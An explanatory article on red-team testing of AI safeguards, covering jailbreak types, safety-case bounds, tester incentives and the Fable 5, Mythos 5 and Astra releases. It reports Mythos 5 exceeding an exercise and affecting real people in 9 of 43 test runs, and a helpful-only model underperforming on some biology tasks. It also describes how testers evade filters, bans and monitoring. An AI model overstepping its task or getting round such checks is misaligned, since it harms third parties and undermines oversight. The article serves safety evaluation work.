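# Maximal-effort testing of AI models with safeguards on, and what it shows about ordinary users

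## What is tested, and how testers stand in for users

Maximal-effort testing of an AI model with its safeguards on is a way to judge, usually before release, how much help with serious harm people could get from the model once it is public. Skilled people with time, money and tools try as hard as they can to get dangerous help from the version that everyone will use. If they get little, developers and government institutes infer that people with less skill and patience should get less. The testing mostly covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, because a single success there could hurt a great many people.

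Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that the US company Anthropic launched in June 2026, went through a test of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to get past the model's protections. None of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of its hacking abilities. Anthropic argued from this, and from its monitoring meant to catch the attacks that do succeed, that Fable posed about the same risk as models already on the market. The company had an interest in that conclusion, because it was contesting an order that had forced it to withdraw the model. Still, it is usual for a developer to draw a conclusion about hundreds of millions of users from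 the failure of a few teams to break the protections.

### Safeguards and the two versions of a model

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes safeguards as technical measures that developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Safeguards come in layers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical developer who has to argue, step by step, that a public model is safe enough. A harmful request to that developer's model would meet the following obstacles.

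The user first needs an account, and identity checks make it hard to open a second one after a ban. An AI input filter then blocks requests that look harmful. If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to. An output filter then reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Every block is recorded. Enough records lead to a suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases staff report the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the filters on the attacks it has learned of.

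Fable 5 has similar layers of safeguards. In a post on the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists filters, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. The company concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that no single layer gives perfect defence, and it relies on the combination.

The safeguarded version is the model as the public gets it, with all of these layers in place. The unsafeguarded version, which developers often call "helpful-only", is the same model after its developer has trained or configured it to answer everything. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and it went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 isn't strictly an unsafeguarded version, since it keeps some safeguards, but the pair shows that the public product still has the dangerous ability and that safeguards block access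 to it. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data or training it away afterwards. Unlike safeguards, this weakens both versions.

### Elicitation and jailbreaks

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model on a given task. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists its methods: wording the input carefully, tuning the model's settings, training the model further on the kind of task in question, adding software that gives it tools or lets it try repeatedly, and breaking any safeguards that are in the way. Worst-case elicitation is elicitation by people who bring at least as much skill and effort as the strongest user of concern could. The test team, or red team, consists of the people and automated tools that try to get past the safeguards. Evasion effort is the time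 or money the team spends getting past the safeguards for a given number of harmful requests.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much help they unlock. Anthropic's filters block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and a minor jailbreak only unlocks requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, so someone who finds one can use it to get help throughout an entire project.

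Definitions of "universal" vary, which affects how much a clean test result shows. Clymer and colleagues reserve the word for a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would give. A method that got answers to every question in the domain but made them somewhat worse would not count. Answers often do get worse, and the size of the drop is called capability loss under jailbreak or, in much of the literature, the jailbreak tax. Anthropic uses "universal" more loosely, for a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards across a range of abilities, so its report that nobody found one rules out more.

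### Three quantities

Suppose, using invented numbers, experts write 100 harmful requests that together cover the steps of a dangerous project. Skilled users can get the model without safeguards to fulfil 80 of them, which is all it is capable of. The best test team works on the safeguarded version for several weeks and gets it to fulfil 30. Ordinary users, meaning people with the public product, no special access, and no expertise in either the harmful field or attacks on safeguards, get it to fulfil 5 on average when they try for the same things.

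A news story could describe any of the three figures as "what the model will help with". Taking the 80 for the public's experience overstates it sixteenfold, and taking the 30 overstates it sixfold. Treating the 5 as a maximum is a worse mistake, because it is an average and a few patient users may be far above it.

The quantities also change for different reasons. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model lowers the 80, and so the most that anyone can get. A better filter lowers the test team's 30 without changing the 80. If somebody posts a working jailbreak on a public forum, the 5 can jump towards the 30 overnight, even though the model, its safeguards and the test team's result haven't changed.

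The 30, unlike the 80, is meaningful only if we know how much time or how many attempts the testers had. A team that gets 30 requests fulfilled in three weeks might have had 12 after the first week and might reach 38 after ten. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer record a curve for each tester, relating hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. On its chemical-weapons test, in reports from November 2026, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent of one another, which in practice they are not, the chance of at least one break would pass one half after 12 attempts at the higher rate and after 50 at the lower. These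 percentages do not describe ordinary users, because Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions in breaking safeguards.

The gap between the 30 and the 5 depends largely on how hard a jailbreak is to find and use. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores this difficulty separately from what the attacker gains. Two of its four measures rate how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and over how many kinds of task. The other two rate how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero on the last measure, however much it unlocks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a similar rating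 system that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

None of the three quantities measures added danger, because none subtracts what a person could achieve without the model, using search engines, books, other tools and other models. That is the baseline, and the increase over it is called uplift. For example, a user who gets 5 answers from a chatbot but could have found 4 of them in a library has gained one.

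### The substitution argument

How much a model would help people who intend mass murder matters most for a release decision, but it is the hardest thing to measure directly because developers can't recruit such people and give them the model. Joshua Clymer, first author of the safety case above, describes an alternative in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The evaluator measures how far a tester can get with the model, using a tester at least as dangerous as the people of concern, whom the essay calls a "bounding adversary". This procedure, which Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, puts an upper limit on how far a human adversary could get by using or modifying the model.

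In symbols, let *f(p, S)* be the number of harmful requests that person *p* gets fulfilled by system *S*. If tester *t* is at least as capable of getting harmful help as user *u*, then

*f(u, S) ≤ f(t, S)*.

If the test team scores 30, no user less capable than the team will score higher. In a full evaluation, the evaluator decides what harm to measure, builds a stand-in task that resembles it, has the test team do its best on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm. The comparison between testers and users covers only the third step, so a poor stand-in task would undermine the conclusion about harm even if the testers were excellent.

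The essay gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the likely pool of such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. Redwood Research concludes that assessing the method comes down to comparing labour and skills. This is persuasive up to a point, but the comparison is a supposition, and the essay gives no count of potential terrorists.

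The inequality holds only if the testers are stronger than the people they stand in for. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers novice misuse actors, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. It requires testers who are more competent on average than these people, at least as well resourced, and properly motivated. Motivation is easy to overlook, but a tester who would rather see the product launch has a reason to stop early, so how testers are chosen and paid matters a great deal.

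Calling testers "more competent" than novices also requires saying what they are more competent at. Anthropic's severity scale separates expertise in the harmful field from expertise in working with AI models, and a person can have plenty of one and none of the other. Skilled jailbreakers who know no chemistry may be better than every novice at evading safeguards and still fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or that they could have asked a better question. A trained chemist who wants to cause harm is not a novice, so a bound for novices would not cover him. If the testers are more competent than novices only "on average", the test supports a cautious estimate for novices as a group. An upper bound on what the most gifted novice could get requires the best tester to outperform that novice.

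The tested system must also match the released one. The safety case breaks this into several claims: the test requests represent what misusers would ask for, the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in the released product, and the model behaves the same way under test as in use. Fable 5 shows how quickly the tested and released systems can diverge. After the dispute with the government, Anthropic trained a new filter and put the model back on the market on 1 July, so the thousands of hours of testing before the launch applied to a slightly different product. This change was harmless because it made the safeguards stricter, and Anthropic reports that a US government testing centre examined both the old safeguards and the new. If Anthropic had instead loosened the safeguards, for example by relaxing a filter after customers complained, the earlier tests would no longer have been evidence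 about the released product.

Finally, conditions have to stay fixed. The essay restricts its claim to "stationary" deployments, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Real deployments do change, as people publish better techniques and build better tools around the model, and no test team can stand in for the entire research community. Clymer proposes repeating the test at intervals and treating conditions as fixed within each interval. The team can read the same published research as the lone wolf, so it should keep pace with him. Repeated testing works only while the developer keeps control of the model on its own servers and can react to a bad result; once the model's files are public, the developer cannot withdraw them. Members of a very large public also share what they find, and a novice who copies an expert's jailbreak benefits from skill that the comparison assumed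 he lacked.

### Bound and estimate

Even when every premise holds, the result is a limit, which may be far from the typical case. If no user gets more than 30, the average is also at most 30, but it could be 28, 5 or 0.1. If a locksmith needs nine hours to open a safe, that is good reason to think an amateur would need at least nine, but it doesn't show whether the amateur would need twenty hours or give up after one.

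Evaluators often widen the gap on purpose. Clymer and colleagues let their testers pick the easiest requests first and learn the score of each answer they submit, advantages a real misuser doesn't have. These advantages make the result a safer bound but less representative of public use. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. If a regulator allowed at most 10 requests in the invented example, the test team's result of 30 would block the release, even though ordinary users get 5.

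Learning about ordinary users takes a different kind of test. When the concern is an inexperienced person, the AI Security Institute advises evaluators to imitate that inexperience in their prompts, for instance by taking them from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. A result obtained this way could come near the 5, but it would be useless as an upper limit on what a determined expert might extract.

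Finding one jailbreak proves that a jailbreak is possible, but thousands of hours without finding one show only that those testers didn't find it in that time, because there are far too many possible inputs to search. The AI Security Institute wrote of its early work that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government acted on a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was minor, and less capable models could find the same software flaws. On that account, the report did not contradict the earlier tests, which had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

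The test team's result of 30 shows that at least 30 of the 100 requests can get through, and a better team might get 50. It is also an upper limit for users weaker than the team, but that depends entirely on how the testers compare with users, which the count doesn't measure. When a test team finds nothing, the developer may still conclude that a weaker user with the same time and the same product would probably have found nothing either. The failed search doesn't support that conclusion for a stronger attacker, or for the same weaker user a year later with a published jailbreak.

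## Why developers test with the safeguards on

A developer doesn't have to attack its safeguards if the model behind them is too weak to help with serious harm. Safeguards only take help away, so nobody should get more out of the safeguarded version than the most skilled user could get out of the unsafeguarded one. In the notation used above, for a user *u* and a stronger tester *t*,

*f(u, safeguarded) ≤ f(t, safeguarded) ≤ f(t, unsafeguarded)*.

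In the invented example, a regulator allowed at most 10 fulfilled requests out of 100. If experts could get only 8 fulfilled with the safeguards off, the model would pass even if its filters worked poorly. If they could get 80, the capability test would no longer support a release, and the developer would have to attack the safeguards to show that they keep people below 10.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this reasoning. It distinguishes two kinds of safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe. In an "inability" case, developers use capability tests to argue that the model can't cause the harm. In a "red teamed" case, they accept that it could, and use the results of test attacks on the safeguards to argue that people won't get access to the dangerous ability.

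The inability case is stronger because it still holds after someone publishes a jailbreak or a filter breaks, while a red-teamed case may fail. Shah and colleagues also say that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but concede that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research. Developers rely on the weaker red-teamed case because, once a model is capable enough, the alternative is to withhold it from the public.

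It is often unclear which argument a model needs. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model crosses CB-1, so the company assumed that it did and applied the matching protections. Anthropic adds that when safeguards keep a risk low, it may study the threshold question in less detail, because less depends on the answer. This saves effort on a hard measurement, but it makes mistakes in testing the safeguards matter more.

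### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model at this level, only to a limited group of organisations that defend critical software. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic declared those safeguards ready in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the vetted defenders.

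When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. The company can therefore decide separately for each field who gets the full model.

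The safeguards have to block a large increase in hacking ability. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced a complete working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports no cyber capability scores for Fable 5, explaining that its filters fired consistently and left users with Opus 4.8. On a set of exploit-writing tasks called ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 steps. But nobody was trying to disguise the work in these ordinary benchmark runs, so they show only that the filters recognise open hacking. An attacker would hide it, which is why Anthropic calls the separate attacks on the safeguards "essential" to judging whether Fable 5 was safe enough for everyone.

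The main tests that Anthropic reports divide between the versions like this:

| Test | Version tested | What Anthropic or the tester concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trials on chemical and biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only version | Treat the model as past CB-1 |
| Biological design tasks and a team exercise | Final Mythos 5 | Short of CB-2, but close to it |
| Hacking benchmarks | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Strong enough to need extra safeguards before general release |
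| The AI Security Institute's simulated networks | Early versions of Mythos 5 | Able to attack small, weakly defended networks once inside |
| Attacks on the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Very hard to break, though not impossible |
| Everyday harmful requests | Both products | About as safe as earlier models |

Without extra instructions from the developer, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of everyday harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%. Both have the same refusal training, and Fable 5's additional filters cover only a few fields. We therefore learn little from a good score on that test about the safeguards the release depended on.

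The versions in the table also don't exactly match their names. Anthropic didn't directly compare the helpful-only version with the finished model, though it expected their abilities to be similar. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small share of the biology tasks. Many outside attackers worked on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The two models' safeguards were similar but not identical, because one part of the filter reads the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model.

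Capability tests still mattered for CB-2. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Although six teams is a small sample, Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short, mainly because the model was weak at original ideas and strategic judgement, and called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It gave Fable 5 broad biology filters, which would limit the damage if the capability judgement was wrong.

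However, filters can't protect against theft. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its files. Testing Fable 5 with its safeguards on doesn't measure that risk, no matter how long the testers spend.

### What counts as strong enough

Anthropic expected its cyber filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it didn't require its safeguards to be unbreakable. It wanted any remaining jailbreak to take enough time and resources that staff could catch it before it was widely used.

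Even under this standard, whether safeguards have failed depends on whether they are meant to block single answers or entire attacks. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the method sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but the institute couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks. It was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic cared mostly about long tasks, which it considers the route to widespread abuse.

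The required strength also depends on the model, and safeguards that are acceptable on one model may be far too weak for its successor. An automated attacker built by Anthropic got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic still uses Opus 4.8 as the safe substitute when Fable 5's filters trigger, because attackers have less to gain from breaking into it.

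After the June suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. This would let officials check separately how dangerous a model is and how well it is protected.

### Astra and its access tiers

OpenAI faced the same decision over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it expanded its safeguard testing before settling the question. This was sensible because safeguards take time to build, and a developer that waits until it is certain of the danger may have none ready.

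By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met its threshold for the Critical label. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench as part of the evidence. OpenAI worried that the problems might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. These results support the Critical label, but they would badly overstate what a typical subscriber gets, because Astra was tested with the access OpenAI gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not as the default product.

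OpenAI reports that the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training methods for the improvement. The remaining 8.5% isn't an estimate of how much harmful help the whole product gives, because OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring. It isn't an upper limit either, because a refusal rate on prepared attacks doesn't show what a team could achieve by inventing new ones. OpenAI did commission such attacks, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch two days later, cites internal and external jailbreak testing as further grounds for calling Astra more robust.

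OpenAI restricted part of what Astra would do instead of selling two products under different names. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the most advanced cyber features went to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. The safeguarded version of Astra therefore differs slightly between users, and the results of a test on one account may not apply to another.

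### What the rules require

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Capability tests should use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate the most that the relevant adversary could extract. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added a separate Safeguards Report, which has to show that the protections work. A group of senior staff reviews this report with the capability findings and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leadership decides.

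The framework sets no minimum number of testing hours and no maximum success rate for attackers, so what counts as "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement. Another loophole, reported by Fortune (2025), would let OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The wording may change, since the company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

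Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.3 when Fable 5 came out, emphasises an argument about overall risk. The company regularly publishes Risk Reports, in which it considers its models' abilities, the likely attackers and the protections together. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the new risks. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. For Mythos 5, the evidence included automated tests, trials with people, attacks by outside experts and assessments by other organisations.

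Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests a model's capabilities first and then attacks its safeguards, following the reasoning at the start of this section. The 2025 version requires a company body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. Because a real attacker may try much harder than the testers, Shah and colleagues advise that the developer should compensate by giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards during the test. They also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because builders tend to overlook the same weaknesses twice.

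The closest thing to a common standard is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to match the elicitation skill that relevant misusers could realistically bring, and to use safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaks. After release, they generally have to give independent evaluators access to both the strongest public version and the version with the fewest safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document to show how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law. It makes sense to tie the standard to the attacker's skill, but a developer that assumes an unskilled attacker can meet it with a modest test.

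### The dispute over which version to test

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. A low score with safeguards on could mean that the safeguards work or that the model knows little. If the model knows little, a more knowledgeable successor could be dangerous even with the same safeguards. A score without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards fail, but not how likely they are to fail.

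To illustrate this, FAR.AI compared four models that are now old. It had no access to unsafeguarded versions, so it measured their knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the filters. It then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. A successful jailbreak of o1 would therefore reveal more chemistry knowledge than one of Gemini, even though their compliance rates were similar.

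FAR.AI presents this as a proof of concept with arbitrary pass marks. Checking whether a model complies with prepared requests is also a much weaker test than weeks of work by a skilled team. But the argument for publishing both capability and safeguarded results is convincing, and developers have moved towards doing so. In early 2025, FAR.AI found that Anthropic reported only capability results for Claude 3.5 and Google reported only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic's 2026 system card contains both.

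Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, thinks even the usual test without safeguards is too weak. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he calls for developers to test versions they have trained specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing new biological weapons. A helpful-only model no longer refuses, but it may still be worse at the task than it would be after that training. If so, the developer underestimates how bad the worst case is and might wrongly conclude that the model needs no safeguards.

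According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, with limited public evidence that it had followed through. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI then made the choice depend on the access people would have, and gave special training as an example for models whose weights it will publish. A commenter on Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because people keep building better software around it. The person who replied agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test them.

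Special training is most relevant when outsiders could do it themselves. Anyone can retrain a model whose files are public, and a state that steals a model's files can retrain it too. Adler's test is therefore the right one for deciding whether to publish the files or how heavily to guard them. A test of the filters is nearly useless for those decisions, because whoever holds the files can run the model without the filters. Adler's test is a poor guide to a model that stays on the developer's servers, unless the developer also lets customers train it. Ordinary users can't retrain such a model, and assuming they could would exaggerate the danger.

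Developers test the safeguarded version because it is the one users have. A developer deciding whether to offer a hosted model to the public needs to know what people can get from the product with its filters and bans in place, which neither a capability test nor special training can show. But the result goes out of date faster than a capability result, as the new filter on Fable 5 showed. It also applies only to customers who face those safeguards. The attacks on Fable 5 can't help Anthropic decide which organisations may use Mythos 5 with the cyber filters lifted. For that decision, Anthropic has to assume that a dishonest partner would get the full ability that the unsafeguarded tests found.

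## Setting up the test: the user, the system and the requests

The people planning a test of a model's safeguards must first decide whom the testers represent, what advantages to give them, which version of the product they attack, and what they should try to get from it. These decisions can affect the result as much as the quality of the safeguards does. The AI Security Institute divides the work into five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all of this justifies relying on the safeguards.

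In the first step, the developer turns its rules for customers into requirements for the product. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. A developer can enforce the rule by banning someone after an attack, but by then the safeguards have already failed the requirement. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that academic researchers who study attacks should likewise put a product's clear safety specifications ahead of abstract ethical principles, and should imitate what real attackers might do.

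### The user

The AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions about them, because otherwise nobody can say whether safeguards "prevent cyberattacks". In Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice, the $30,000 limit determines what testers may buy, which can include other AI tools, hired help and jailbreaks that are for sale. The two or more weeks of work determine how long testers need to keep going, and the lack of experience determines how much knowledge testers can assume when writing requests.

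In setting the two-week minimum, Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice would need at least that much work to cause a large-scale disaster by the route in question. If a few good answers were enough, the definition would leave out people who could cause such a disaster, and the developer would have little time to notice them. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

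A casual user requires a different test. He might spend one evening trying whatever he finds on a forum, using an ordinary subscription. Testers who represent him should get about three hours, one account and only published jailbreaks, and they should stop at the first ban, because he probably would. They should measure the share of such evenings that end with real help. This test is small enough to repeat hundreds of times, but testers would learn almost nothing from it about someone who comes back every day for a month.

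A funded group, by contrast, might hire a specialist in the harmful field and several people skilled at attacking AI models, keep spare accounts, and work for a year. To simulate such a group, the developer needs a team with both kinds of expertise and far more time, and it can't assume that bans will make the group give up. The AI Security Institute's principles don't cover theft of the model's files, so a developer worried about such a group needs a separate assessment of its own security.

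Published scores often don't make clear what kind of user they apply to. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. These are roughly the techniques a casual user could copy, so a high score is some evidence that a model's safeguards would hold against such a user, but weak evidence that they would hold against a novice with $30,000 and several weeks.

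The usual mistake is to test against one kind of user and draw a conclusion about another. Readers can suspect this mistake when a report concludes that "malicious actors" can't get dangerous help but doesn't specify their skill level, budget or available time. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the result applies to bored teenagers or to a criminal organisation.

### The testers and their advantages

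Hired testers differ from real attackers in ways that mostly make the safeguards look better than they are. They get tired, their contracts end, and they have no plans of their own that depend on success. Developers can make up for this by paying testers for success and giving them the advantages that Google DeepMind's Shah and colleagues recommend.

To make up for the motivation its contractors lack, the hypothetical developer in the safety case pays them a flat wage and a bonus for getting harmful requests fulfilled. It also runs a public competition whose participants earn money only when they succeed. It drops contractors who do much worse than the others, partly so that the rest don't lose interest, and nobody on the team may own shares in the company. The developer also pays testers to avoid detection by its monitoring, because otherwise they would use attacks that would quickly get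 a real user banned.

Knowledge of the safeguards makes up for the testers' small number and short schedule. A large public can learn how a filter behaves through months of trial and error. A team of twenty with six weeks can't repeat all of that, but it can start from a description of how the filters work. Testers should know at least everything about the safeguards that the developer plans to publish at launch, because otherwise the first customers will know more than the testers did.

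Testers can loosen the filters to compensate for attackers who are more skilled than they are. If the team gets almost nothing past a weakened filter, the developer has good reason to think the full-strength filter has some margin. If the team succeeds, the result is hard to interpret, because the full-strength filter might have stopped the same attacks. A test with loosened filters can therefore provide much stronger evidence for a product's safety than against it, and it should accompany a test at full strength.

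Independent testing makes up for the blind spots of the people who built the safeguards, and for their interest in a good result. The AI Security Institute considers outside testing, or outside review of the developer's own tests, an important part of the evidence. But external evaluators aren't always independent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules, have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess, and face potential conflicts of interest. It would help to know who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish a bad result without permission.

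None of these advantages teaches a tester chemistry or biology. Clymer and colleagues hire their contractors for skill in getting past safeguards, and rely on other experts to write the requests and the scoring rules. The testers then need some way to find out whether an answer is any good, and the safety case compares three arrangements:

- Testers don't know the right answer and pay a heavy penalty for each wrong one they submit. This is the most realistic, since a novice who follows bad instructions loses time.
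- Testers don't know the right answer but can submit as often as once every five minutes without a penalty, and they see each score.
- Testers know the right answer from the start and only have to get the model to produce it. This is the most generous to them, and the developer has to stop them from simply pasting in the answer for the model to repeat.

Clymer and colleagues choose the middle arrangement. The scores replace much of the checking a domain expert would otherwise do, but only for requests already on the list. When a team without domain knowledge gets little from the model, the filters may have worked well, or the testers may not have known what to ask. In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) recommended that developers put subject-matter experts on their test teams and teach the teams common ways around safeguards. Mixing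 experts and jailbreakers probably reduces the risk that testers don't know what to ask more than adding jailbreakers would.

The number of testers and the hours they worked, which developers like to report, mean little if the testers were salaried employees with no bonus, or if nobody on the team could recognise a dangerous answer. A large total of hours is a warning sign when the report gives no information on the testers' pay, prior knowledge, employer or expertise.

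### The system

The AI Security Institute asks developers to describe three groups of safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, limit what people with access can get. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep dangerous people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as fixing newly discovered weaknesses, keep the others effective. A realistic test has to reproduce all three groups and give testers the same tools that customers get. If the public product can search the web and run code but testers only have a plain chat window, they may fail at tasks a subscriber could finish.

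Many well-known results come from models in a different configuration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards of released models. The AI Security Institute did this when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the evaluators had switched off the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 has and had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. This is important evidence about the model's behaviour and the dangers of testing, but it doesn't show what a Fable 5 subscriber could get. Anthropic states the configuration in a single sentence, and a similar sentence is worth looking for in any report of this kind.

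#### Bans and repairs

If testers keep losing their accounts to bans during the main test, they spend their time getting new ones instead of looking for weaknesses, and the results vary more by chance. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts, tell them when they would have been banned, and add time to their record. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and regain access. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks.

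For example, suppose a tester spends 6 hours getting ten requests fulfilled and is banned twice. If the second team needed 8 hours on average to get back in, the tester's recorded time is 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 hours. That total goes into the curve relating effort to requests fulfilled. Contractors can't try illegal ways of getting back in, so experts have to estimate how much time those would save. Treating a ban purely as lost time is probably cautious for novices, some of whom would give up or worry about the police. For a funded group with spare accounts, 8 hours may be far too high an estimate.

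Repairs to the safeguards need a similar adjustment. The hypothetical developer's experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day. A tester with a working jailbreak, however, could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the daily repair, which would make the product look much weaker than it is. During the test, the developer therefore makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

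#### What happens after a block

When Fable 5's filters block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so the user may still get help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filters stop 95 of 100 harmful requests and Fable 5 gives useful answers to the other five. If Opus 4.8 gives useful answers to 20 of the 95, the user gets 25 useful answers in total, but testers who count every block as a success for the safeguards would report only five.

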